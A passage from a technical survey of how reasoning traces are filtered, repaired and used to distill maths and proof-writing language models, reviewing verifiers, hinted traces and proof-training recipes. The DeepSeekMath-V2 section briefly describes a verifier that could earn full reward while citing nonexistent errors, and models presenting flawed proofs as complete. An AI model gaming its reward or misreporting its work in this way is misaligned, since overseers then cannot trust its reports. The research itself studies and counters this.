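| Verifier trained on Lean labels, 4 billion parameters | Olympiad proofs | Balanced accuracy 66.4% |
| Same model trained on human labels for short solutions | Olympiad proofs | Balanced accuracy 57.0% |

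The verifier in the last row accepted about 79% of the Olympiad proofs, although human graders had marked only 30% as fully correct. If it accepts a share $a$ of the correct proofs and a share $b$ of the incorrect ones, then

$$0.3a + 0.7b = 0.79, \qquad \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = 0.57$$

which gives $a \approx 0.89$ and $b \approx 0.75$. Filtering with this verifier would raise the share of correct proofs only from 30% to about 34%. The version trained on Lean labels is better but still modest. When it chose one proof from 16, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

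Adding more judges may not help much either. On a separate set of 200 proofs, four frontier models each labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect fewer than one proof on which all four made a mistake, but there were 26. Some of these cases reflect the benchmark's conventions, such as how it labels a proof that stops early, but the models clearly share some weaknesses.

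None of these tests trained a student on the filtered traces. Zhong and colleagues used their checker to send errors back to a model for correction, which raised the number of AIME problems solved from 25 to 27 out of 30. That is encouraging, but a checker that helps a model correct its errors may not be good at selecting training data.

### How false alarms remove long attempts

A checker that rejects a trace if it flags any step is more likely to reject a sound trace the longer the trace is. If it wrongly flags each sound step independently with probability $f$, it keeps a trace of $T$ sound steps with probability $(1-f)^T$.

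| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 2% | 82% | 45% | 2% |

The last column is realistic, because the R1 traces in Li and colleagues' data averaged more than 200 steps. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would keep about 90 of every 100 sound 10-step traces, but only 13 of every 100 sound 200-step traces. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which would reduce this effect. But long traces also contain errors that are later abandoned, and a checker may flag these correctly even though they are not a good reason to reject the trace.

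Filtering also leaves a larger share of faulty traces on hard problems, because fewer of the traces are sound to begin with. Suppose a filter had the error rates that Zhong and colleagues measured on school problems, at every trace length. Given 100 traces, 50 of them sound, it would keep about 44 sound and 5 faulty ones, so 90% of the result would be sound. Given 100 traces on a hard problem, 5 of them sound, it would keep about 4 sound and 9 faulty ones. It would remove most of the traces, and about two-thirds of the rest would still be faulty.

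A filter for hard problems should therefore try to remove the worst traces rather than keep only perfect ones. It can ignore abandoned branches and require two checks to agree before rejecting a trace. It can also rank traces against others for the same problem, instead of applying one threshold to all problems, so that it doesn't drop a problem because its solutions are long. These measures are sensible given the arithmetic, but they haven't been tested in training.

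### An order of filtering

The order below starts with checks that need little compute, so that fewer traces reach the judges that need more. It then puts more harmful errors before milder ones.

| Order | What to remove | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traces with no final answer or long repeated passages | Judgement |
| 2 | The 10% to 20% that branch most, compared with traces for problems of similar difficulty | Filtering experiment, on right-answer traces only; the comparison by difficulty is judgement |
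| 3 | Traces whose solution relies on an invented formula, lemma or check | Insertion experiment for the harm; no filtering experiment |
| 4 | Traces with a break in the argument that the final solution depends on | Insertion experiment for the harm; no filtering experiment |
| 5 | Traces that answer a different question | Judgement, by analogy with swapped traces |
| 6 | Traces with a slip that spreads through the solution, if a program can't correct it | Insertion experiments for the harm; correction is judgement |

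The full sequence of checks is a judgement, since these studies tested filters and errors separately. A single model call could cover the third, fourth and fifth checks. Isolated slips can stay in the traces, as can mistakes that are corrected later in the same trace.

The table omits length because the experiment on removing the longest traces is evidence against filtering by it. After each check, a developer can also count how many hard problems still have at least one trace. If a check removes many of these problems, the fair comparison is a student trained on a random sample of the same size, drawn from the traces available before that check and with the original mix of difficulty.

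## Turning failed attempts into correct solutions

A developer who can't find sound traces for hard problems can try to produce them by giving the teacher a hint, correcting a failed attempt or starting from an expert's solution. Most of these methods work better than discarding the problem. It is still unknown whether they work better than keeping the failed traces, because none of the studies below also trained a student on the original failures.

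### Showing the teacher the answer

The simplest way to repair a failed attempt is to give the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that training on these traces can make a student much worse, even though every trace passes the correctness filter.

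For each problem, they had Qwen3-8B write two traces with an ordinary prompt and two with a prompt that gave the answer and asked for a trace that led to it. They kept the 935 problems for which both prompts produced a trace that reached the correct answer, and used the first such trace from each prompt. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the ordinary traces and another on the answer-conditioned ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

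| Benchmark | Ordinary traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training. Training on the ordinary traces left that score unchanged, while training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it by about 16 points. There was no drop on the easiest problems and a drop of about 20 points on the two hardest levels.

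The answer-conditioned traces were usually shorter, so Lee and colleagues cut each ordinary trace to the length of its counterpart, keeping the correct answer. The student trained on these scored 95.0%, so length did not cause the gap. Raising the output limit didn't close it. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces failed to give an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student, and scored 9.5 points lower on problems that both finished.

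To locate the cause, they kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the teacher to derive the solution before stating the answer, the student scored 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions led to 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the teacher to reason towards the answer rather than from letting it see the answer.

With the original instruction, 47% of the traces stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of ordinary traces. A student trained only on those early-answer traces scored 64.2%, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Deleting the line that first stated the answer, about 1.4% of a typical trace, raised the early-answer student's score to 88.8%. A student that imitates such a line learns to state an answer before it has a basis for it.

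The loss ranged from 1 to 30 points across eight models. It also appeared on programming problems but not on multiple-choice questions.

The teacher could solve all 935 problems without help, so this experiment isolates the effect of the prompt but doesn't cover problems that need repair. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing repair when they took the ordinary right-answer traces and added answer-conditioned traces for problems that the teacher had failed. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fell from 92.2% to 90.7%. Discarding the failed problems was better for both models, although Qwen3-8B already scored so close to the maximum that extra problems could hardly have helped it.

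### Adding the hint where the teacher becomes unsure

HEAL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also relies on the known answer, but on the hardest problems it keeps the opening that the teacher wrote unaided. It has five steps:

1. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, attempts each of 919 AIME problems 30 times, and the right-answer traces form the basic training set.
2. If it solves a problem fewer than 15 times, it makes 30 more attempts with the answer in the prompt.
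3. If it solves a problem at most once, HEAL takes ten wrong attempts and finds the point in each where the teacher became unsure. The teacher then writes 20 new continuations from that point, with the answer as a hint.
4. A filter removes the fifth of the hinted traces that look most like shortcuts.
5. The student trains on the basic set, then on a mixture that includes the traces from step 2, and finally on one that also includes the repaired traces from step 3.

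HEAL measures uncertainty by the entropy of the teacher's next-token probabilities. If $H(s_t)$ is the average entropy of the tokens in step $t$, and the attempt has $L$ steps, the last step to keep is

$$t^* = \arg\max_{1 < t < L/3}\big[H(s_t) - H(s_{t-1})\big] - 1$$

For example, if the largest rise comes at step 6, HEAL keeps the first five steps. It looks for this rise only in the first third of the attempt, on the theory that an early planning mistake ruins everything after it.

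The filter looks for a step that the teacher finds surprising but that leaves it almost certain of the answer, which suggests a jump to a known result. For each step it calculates

$$R_t = \frac{\text{perplexity of step } t}{\text{surprisal of the correct answer after step } t + 0.01}$$

and it ranks traces by their highest peak, ignoring the last two steps. GPT-5.4 judged 8 of 30 repaired traces to be invalid or shortcuts before filtering, and 3 of 30 afterward.

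The table shows each student's average accuracy on five benchmarks. For the middle two columns, the developers discarded every failed attempt. For the "equal budget" column, they used HEAL's extra attempts for ordinary sampling, up to 260 per problem.

| Student | Before training | 30 attempts | Equal budget | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.6 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.1 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
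| Gemma-4-E4B | 60.9 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

HEAL therefore beat discarding by 2.8 to 7.8 points at equal budget. Part of this gain came from training in stages. Without the stages, the first student averaged 54.7%, still 3.6 points above discarding at equal budget. Without the local repairs, it averaged 54.4%. Repairing from a random point raised that to 56.1%, and choosing the point by entropy raised it to 58.9%.

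These gains are hard to reconcile with the losses Lee and colleagues found, since both studies used traces written by a model that could see the answer. The filter explains at most part of the difference, because the first student averaged 54.2% without it. HEAL's students had more room to improve, and a separate, larger model wrote their traces. Hinted traces also made up only 39% of the data.

*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) limits the hint further. Its method, DART, uses the answer to replace an uncertain step in a failed attempt with a different one. The model then finishes the solution without the answer in its prompt. In six tests, training on DART's traces raised coverage by 0.2 to 4.6 points compared with discarding the problems the model had first missed. Each result comes from a single training run, using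 the best checkpoint for that test.

### Rewriting the instructions until the teacher succeeds

A hint doesn't have to contain the answer. In *PROOF-Gen*, by Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), a stronger model writes advice for each failed task. The tasks are mainly customer-service requests that a model handles by calling software tools, and a program checks the outcome.

The teacher, GPT-4o, attempts a task. If it fails, GPT-5.1 reads the record of the attempt and the checking program's feedback, then writes a "cheatsheet" of advice, such as what order to run diagnostic tools in. GPT-4o starts again with the cheatsheet added to its instructions, and GPT-5.1 revises the cheatsheet after each further failure, up to ten rounds in all. When GPT-4o succeeds, the developers delete the cheatsheet and keep the successful attempt for training.

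GPT-4o had solved only 158 of 2,171 telecom tasks unaided. The loop recovered 279 of 300 sampled failures, though 15 of those 279 succeeded on a rerun without any cheatsheet. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, it recovered 89 of 264 failures.

Training on the unaided and recovered successes together raised Qwen3-4B's score on new telecom tasks from 13.2% to 52.9% and Gemma 4 E4B's from 23.1% to 33.3%. On BFCL, the two models gained 1.9 and 7.2 points, respectively. Discarding the failures and training only on the unaided successes did not improve either model's task completion on either benchmark.

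Some of the telecom gain may come from having 437 examples instead of 158, and the training and test tasks can share templates. The failed attempts may also be worth keeping, since about 70% of those in telecom made more than half of the right tool calls. Ta and colleagues argue that partly correct attempts wouldn't help, because the student needs to see the decisive action that the teacher missed. But they infer this from the results for unaided successes, which include no failed attempts, so they haven't tested it.

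The loop works much better with a stronger adviser. It recovered 80 of 82 failures when GPT-5.1 wrote the cheatsheets, but only 20 when GPT-4o advised itself. GPT-5.1 could also solve 250 of the 300 telecom failures directly when it reasoned at length, so the loop is partly a cheaper way to use a stronger model. But one round of its own advice raised GPT-5.1's total to 295, which suggests that the method can help even when no stronger model is available.

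### Making small corrections to the student's own attempts

A teacher's traces may differ greatly from anything the student would write. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) start from the student's failures instead. They select problems that the student fails in all 16 attempts, then ask another model, the "projector", to correct each new failed attempt with the smallest possible change.

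A program checks the corrected answer and finds the tokens that changed. If the attempt ABCD becomes AXCZ, the wrong tokens are B and D, and their replacements are X and Z. Training applies the DPO loss only to those tokens, raising the probability of X and Z relative to B and D. The student also imitates any correct solutions of its own. It then attempts the problems again, and the projector corrects its new mistakes.

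The paper gives a theoretical reason for keeping the edits small. The student's shortfall from the best achievable performance, after its best training round, is at most

$$H\Delta(\varepsilon + \gamma) + \eta m H$$

where $H$ is the maximum length in tokens, $m$ is the average number of edited tokens, and $\eta$ limits how much one changed token can affect a later decision. The first term covers imperfect learning, with $\Delta$ the most that one bad token can cost. If $m$ stays fixed as solutions get longer, the second term grows in proportion to $H$. If the projector rewrites everything, $m$ grows with $H$ and the term grows as $H^2$. The bound is useful only when $\eta$ is small, which is doubtful for a calculation in which one number determines all the later ones.

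The experiments do favor small edits. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy after training on GSM8K problems that it had always failed.

| Source of the correct solution | Problems it trained on | Other GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | about 95.5% |
| Smallest edit by a strong projector | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| Reference solution from the data set | 48.9% | 74.4% |
| Edit by a copy of the student, given the answer | 21.9% | 92.4% |

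When the projector rewrote much more of each attempt, accuracy on the training problems was less than half what it was with the smallest edits. Training the student only on its own rare successes achieved 16% of the full method's accuracy on those problems.

The middle column mostly measures whether the student learned solutions it had practiced. Gains on new problems were much smaller. After training on 501 hard MATH problems, Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 1.3% to 5.6% on 127 other MATH problems of the same kind, and from 1.1% to 2.0% on hard problems from other sources. The best competing method reached 3.1% and 1.6%.

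Small corrections are also difficult to obtain. Even when given the answer, Qwen3-32B could correct only 9.2% of the failed GSM8K attempts, or 16.7% after two rounds of revision. Small corrections also weren't always the best training target. On the MATH problems used for training, a rival method that didn't keep its corrections small reached 13.6%, compared with 3.1% for Deshmukh and colleagues' method, though it lowered the student's accuracy on other MATH problems more.

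### Expanding expert solutions

Human experts can solve problems that no available model can, but their solutions make poor training text. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, found that a student model performed worse after being trained to imitate expert solutions directly. They attribute this to experts skipping steps when they write for human readers, and to the solutions lacking the searching and self-correction that models rely on.

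The DAIL method first gives a copy of the student the expert solution and has it write a fuller version in its own style. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these versions were about four times as long as the expert solutions. Reasoning models such as Qwen3 tend to mention the solution they have been given, so for them the student proposes each token without the solution. The copy that has the solution keeps the token if it assigns that token a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise substitutes its own.

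The fuller version can still jump to a result that the copy has read. To discourage this, DAIL compares the student $M_\theta$ with the copy that has the full solution, $M_T$, and with another copy that has only a list of intermediate results, $M_{NR}$. At each token it minimizes

$$D(M_\theta \,\|\, M_T) - \gamma\, D(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{NR})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. This moves the student towards reasoning that uses the whole solution and away from reasoning that merely connects known results.

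Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 AIME problems that it had failed in 32 attempts. The model's pass@128 rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 2025, and by about 4 to 5 points on two harder benchmarks. Single-attempt accuracy changed by a point or less. When the model was given only the answer to justify, without the expert's reasoning, training made it worse.

Mendes and colleagues also collected 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Qwen3 models trained on these reached roughly the same pass@128 on mathematics benchmarks with half as many tokens. However, each rewritten trace was cut off after 256 tokens, so the models never trained on a complete rewritten proof. They were also tested only on final answers, not on whether they could write a proof.

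### Grading the student's tokens

On-policy distillation doesn't need a correct solution. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token. In the version that Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) use in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, token $y_t$ receives the score

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is 0.29. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −1.79.

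Li and colleagues had each teacher attempt every problem in a large mathematics collection four times. They made one set of 25,000 problems that the teacher always solved, another of 25,000 that it never solved, and a third chosen at random. Students trained on the three sets reached nearly identical accuracy on six benchmarks, for every pair of teacher and student.

"Never solved" is a loose description, because a teacher that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail four attempts in a row 41% of the time. Still, the result also held for problems chosen by the student's failures. One student averaged 41.4% whether it trained on all the problems or only on those it had just failed four times.

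No student trained on the teacher's failed attempts, which served only to sort the problems. Imitating a failed trace would reinforce its false steps, but on-policy distillation makes a false step less likely if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does. A teacher can give useful scores this way even if it can't complete the whole solution. The result therefore supports keeping unsolved problems in the training data, but it doesn't show that the failed solutions are worth imitating.

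In on-policy distillation, a teacher that shares the student's mistake won't discourage it. Deshmukh and colleagues also point out that after an early error, the teacher is grading text that builds on that error. In their experiments, on-policy distillation usually balanced learning hard problems and keeping existing abilities less well, but for one student on GSM8K it reached 49.6% on the hard problems, compared with 23.6% for their method.

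It also requires the teacher's token probabilities, and it works best when teacher and student come from the same base model. Li and colleagues found that a stronger teacher from a different base model produced a much weaker student than a less accurate teacher from the student's own base model.

### When repair is worth the cost

If the teacher sometimes solves a problem, more attempts may be enough to get a correct trace. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, eight attempts will produce at least one correct trace 57% of the time. At a 1% chance, they will do so only 8% of the time, and repairing a failed attempt becomes more attractive.

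Aichberger and colleagues measured this trade-off on 6,200 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had initially failed. DART recovered 48% of them, while eight fresh attempts per problem recovered 35%. Compared with the fresh attempts, DART used 39% more computation per problem attempted, about the same per problem recovered, and 30% less per right-answer trace. These figures exclude the computation used to divide traces into steps. On MATH-500, DART also solved some problems that 1,024 ordinary attempts had missed. Expert solutions are much more expensive. Mendes and colleagues cite a possible cost of over $1,000 each, so expert solutions make sense only where a few hundred can improve the student.

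Repair with an answer hint also depends on a correct answer key. If the key is wrong, the teacher's correct answer may be marked as a failure. Showing the teacher the key then prompts it to argue for a false answer, and the correctness filter will keep that argument because its answer matches the key. Wrong keys are probably more common among problems that a good teacher always fails, so it's worth checking the key before attempting repairs.

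When a problem has no known answer, no expert solution and no reliable way to check a result, a developer can't tell whether a repaired solution is correct. A model can still revise its attempt, but the revision is another unverified trace. The remaining choices are to drop the problem, filter the traces and train on what is left, or use on-policy distillation if a suitable teacher is available.

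For problems with known answers, it would be easy to compare training on repaired attempts with training on the original wrong ones. HEAL already produces both. Training one student model on each set, with equal amounts of text, would show how much the repairs help.

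## Training models to write proofs

One invalid step can void a proof, so a grader has to judge every step. In a numerical problem, by contrast, a student model can make a harmless slip and still get full marks for the right number.

A model asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even might write both numbers as 2k + 1, add them to get 4k + 2, and note that this is even. The algebra is right and the conclusion is true, but the argument covers only the case where the two numbers are equal, because it uses k for both. A valid proof needs a second variable: (2j + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2(j + k + 1).

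### How small error rates add up

If each step of a proof is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a proof of $n$ steps is valid with probability $p^n$. For 50 steps that are each valid 98% of the time, this gives

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so a student that gets 49 steps in 50 right would write a valid proof only about a third of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need about 99.8% of its steps to be valid. Small changes in the step rate also matter a great deal. If training on flawed proofs lowered it from 98% to 97%, the share of valid proofs would fall from 36% to 22%.

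Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, which leaves more proofs free of errors than the formula predicts. A model can also reread its work and repair it. But *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark for formal proofs, gives direct evidence that whole proofs are much harder than their parts. It takes single steps from written solutions and tests whether models can prove each one separately. With one attempt, the open model Kimi-K3 proved 70.7% of the steps but only 7.1% of the complete exercises they came from. Seven or eight independent steps per exercise would produce a gap of that size. A limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt probably made the complete exercises harder too.

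The models could often prove some steps of the exercises they failed. Goedel-V2-8B, a model specialized in formal proofs, could prove at least one step in 78% of its failed exercises, but three-quarters of the steps in only 5%.

### Right answers without valid proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges with olympiad experience graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. In one part of the project, the problems had numerical answers, and the judges graded only solutions that reached the right answer, to see how many also contained a valid proof. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered o3's score by almost 30 points but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only about 8.

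The gap was still there in 2026. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compared ways of grading 200 solutions to competition problems. Checking the final answer alone agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on the whole proof only 73% of the time. Adding a check that every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact raised agreement to 91.5%. Most of the 27% disagreement probably came from right answers with incomplete or faulty proofs. Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in a smaller share of right-answer traces, one in six, but they did not count missing reasons as errors.

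The strongest models now do well under the stricter standard. On 382 competition problems, Petrov and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a right answer with a complete justification 93.4% of the time, compared with 60.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.1% for Qwen3-8B. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. Flawed training proofs are therefore mainly a concern for smaller student models and for problems that even the best teacher models can't prove.

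Some proofs fail because of what the model leaves out. When Petrov and colleagues asked models to be as brief as possible, the typical model's accuracy fell by 10.9 points because the shorter proofs skipped steps that needed justification. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that models often averaged about 0.88 out of 1 in analysis, but the share of their proofs that reached the pass mark of 0.9 was lower. Many received 0.75, the score for a plausible structure with a few subtle but fatal gaps.

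Flawed proofs also rarely include an admission of failure. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus*, only 114 include a statement that the model could not solve the problem. A developer can't find the others by looking for signs of doubt, and a student model trained to imitate them may learn to present a flawed argument as a complete proof.

### Flawed proofs as models and as labelled examples

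Developers can train a student model to imitate a flawed proof, or they can mark the proof as flawed and train the student to judge or revise it.

| Use | Text the student is given | Text it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Problem | Flawed proof |
| Judging | Problem and flawed proof | Critique and score |
| Revising | Problem, flawed proof and critique | Revised proof |

Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the flawed proof, $v$ for the critique and $y'$ for the revision. The three training losses are then

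$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad -\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y), \qquad -\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, y, v)$$

Only the first loss directly rewards the student for writing the false steps in $y$, because the other two put $y$ in the prompt. With the proof about odd numbers, imitation teaches the student to use one letter for two quantities, judging teaches it to point out this error, and revising teaches it to correct the error by adding a second letter.

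Training a model to judge and revise proofs requires reliable critiques, which unverified proofs don't come with. If a critique is wrong, the student learns to reject sound steps or accept false ones.

### QED-Nano and the choice of proofs to imitate

*QED-Nano*, by Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a direct test of imitating flawed proofs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has only 4 billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

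The team collected about 5,000 problems from a mathematics forum and contest archives. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model trained for proofs, then wrote several solutions to the problems. The team kept 7,500 solutions to 4,300 problems, requiring each solution to have a finished reasoning section and a separate proof. They did not require the proofs to be correct, because incorrect ones might still teach the student something about proof writing.

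They compared this set with a stricter one of 4,300 correct proofs, each for a different problem. The student trained on the smaller set reached a higher final score on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems. The team started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint of that run.

This result favors correct proofs, but the stricter set differed in having neither incorrect proofs nor repeated problems.

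| | Correct proofs only | Correct and incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One proof per problem | 4,300 proofs, higher score | Not tested |
| More than one for some problems | Not tested | 7,500 proofs, lower score |

Testing either of the missing combinations would help separate the two effects. There is a little evidence that repetition is not the cause. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on problems with numerical answers, a student model did equally well whether it was trained on many traces for each of a few problems or a few traces for each of many problems. But nobody has shown that this holds for proofs.

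Both sets seem to cover the same 4,300 problems. If so, the comparison isn't confounded by problem difficulty, as most ablations of the correctness filter are. The teacher would also have proved every problem at least once, so the experiment wouldn't cover problems that the teacher can't prove, where filtering for correctness would leave no proofs. Assuming that the 4,300 correct proofs came from the larger set, at most 3,200 of its 7,500 proofs (43%) were incorrect.

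The next table gives scores in percent. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs. IMO-AnswerBench checks only final answers. The two proof benchmarks give partial credit, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the proofs are valid.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
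| The same, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (the teacher) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score on IMO-ProofBench but raised final-answer accuracy by only 1.7 points. The student seems to have learned mainly to set out and justify its arguments, not to solve more problems. This fits the team's observation that the original model's proofs often argued in circles or simplified without justification, which they attribute to its earlier training for right answers. The fine-tuned scores appear to come from the student trained on correct proofs, since the paper labels them as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

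Fine-tuning also made failed attempts extremely long. No training text had more than 45,000 tokens, but the student often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its proof was incorrect, repeating itself or wandering until it reached the length limit. Qu and colleagues saw this even with their best settings, so choosing correct proofs evidently did not prevent it. They attribute the problem to the student imitating a much stronger teacher and copying the look of a long proof without the reasoning.

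### What reinforcement learning added

In the next stage, the student wrote its own proofs, and another model scored each one from 0 to 7. Every problem had a rubric listing the partial results that earn points and the errors that lose them, so a flawed proof with one useful lemma could score higher than a worthless one. The student again learned from flawed proofs, but this time each had a score.

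Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of attempts ran over the length limit, so the scores gave the student model less information about which reasoning worked. The team trained it in short stretches, each followed by a summary that the next attempt continued from. This shortened the responses and made training more stable.

Reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench and 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but only 0.5 points on IMO-ProofBench, well within the variation between runs. The team then achieved a much larger gain on IMO-ProofBench by generating many attempts, having the model combine them over several rounds, and choosing the best. This used about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt, and brought the 4-billion-parameter model close to its teacher's performance.

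Another way of combining attempts can improve a model's proofs while making its final answers less accurate. Qu and colleagues used prompts from DeepSeekMath-V2 that call for rejecting any solution that skips details. This procedure raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench to 54%, but lowered its score on IMO-AnswerBench from 66.3% to 58.3%. Some of the rejected solutions had used reasonable shortcuts to reach the right answer, and were replaced by solutions that looked more rigorous but got the answer wrong. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's final-answer accuracy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

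### DeepSeekMath-V2 and training a judge

The teacher in that experiment had also learned from flawed proofs, mostly as labelled data. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Experts then scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

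The team used these scores to train a verifier, which writes a critique of a proof and then scores the proof. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's. The verifier could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the errors it cited didn't exist. To fix this, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the errors named in a critique were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

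The verifier then graded a model that wrote proofs, each followed by an assessment of its own work. If the output had the right format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1 - |s' - s|\right) m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. A valid proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A proof with a fatal error earns 0.24 if the model describes the error correctly, but nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect. This gave the model a reason to find its own mistakes, which it had rarely done when prompted to write and assess a proof in one response.

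Shao and colleagues were more selective about what the model imitated. Between rounds, they combined the writing and judging skills in one model using rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only attempts that pass a check. Most flawed proofs therefore seem to have entered training as scored attempts or as material to judge, not as text to copy.

New proofs also need labels, and in the last two rounds the team labeled them without experts. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked every reported error several times. If enough confirmed critiques gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed none of the reported errors, it received 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. The process needs no answer key or reference proof, so developers could use it on problems with no known solution.

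Checking a proof repeatedly can catch errors that a single check would probably miss. If each critique has a 5% chance of finding a flaw and the critiques are independent, the chance that 64 of them all miss it is about 4%. Shao and colleagues used 64 critiques per proof in their most intensive search, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). But adding more critiques won't help if they all miss the same kind of error.

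### The Nemotron olympiad recipe

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, but were much less selective about the proofs it was trained to imitate.

The team started with 15,879 difficult proof problems and had a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempt each one several times. When no attempt seemed fully correct, the teacher revised its work up to three times, using critiques of the earlier attempts. The team removed text that was unfinished, empty, badly formatted or at the length limit. A proof or revision could stay if it contained a solution and a self-evaluation, whether or not the proof was correct. The final set still covered 15,818 of the problems, whereas a correctness filter would probably have removed many of the hardest.

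| What the student learned to write | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 58,543 | 14% |
| Revised proofs | 67,971 | 16% |
| Critiques and scores of proofs | 236,360 | 57% |
| Checks of critiques and self-evaluations | 52,016 | 13% |

About 70% of the examples trained the student to judge proofs. The team did select these by score, keeping every valid critique that gave a proof 0.5 or 1 but only some of those that gave it 0, so that incorrect proofs would not dominate.

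Because the 58,543 proofs include self-evaluations, they fall somewhere between unlabelled and labelled examples. If a proof ends with a self-evaluation that identifies an unjustified lemma, the student trains on both the flaw and its label. But the training loss covers every token, so the student still learns to write the unjustified lemma before flagging it.

The team tested three versions of the model on 30 problems worth 210 points in total. Each version wrote, judged and revised its own proofs, so the scores measure the whole system, not just proof writing.

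| Version | Points from accepted proofs, round 1 | Final points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned on the data above | 70 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning from the original | 47 | 180 |

Fine-tuning doubled the first-round score, but after eight rounds the original model scored almost as high. Reinforcement learning, which had the larger lasting effect, used 9,597 problems that the model had proved in one, two or three of four attempts. The team excluded problems that it failed to prove in all four.

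Fine-tuning made the model a stricter judge of proofs. The original and fine-tuned versions each judged 300 proofs eight times per proof, and three outside models had also graded the proofs. When a proof was accepted only if all eight judgements gave it full marks, the original version accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs and the fine-tuned version accepted 4.5%. The fine-tuned version also rejected 69.1% of the correct proofs, compared with 22.8% for the original. It would therefore be a poor filter for scarce proofs of hard problems, but a useful check on whether to stop searching for a proof.

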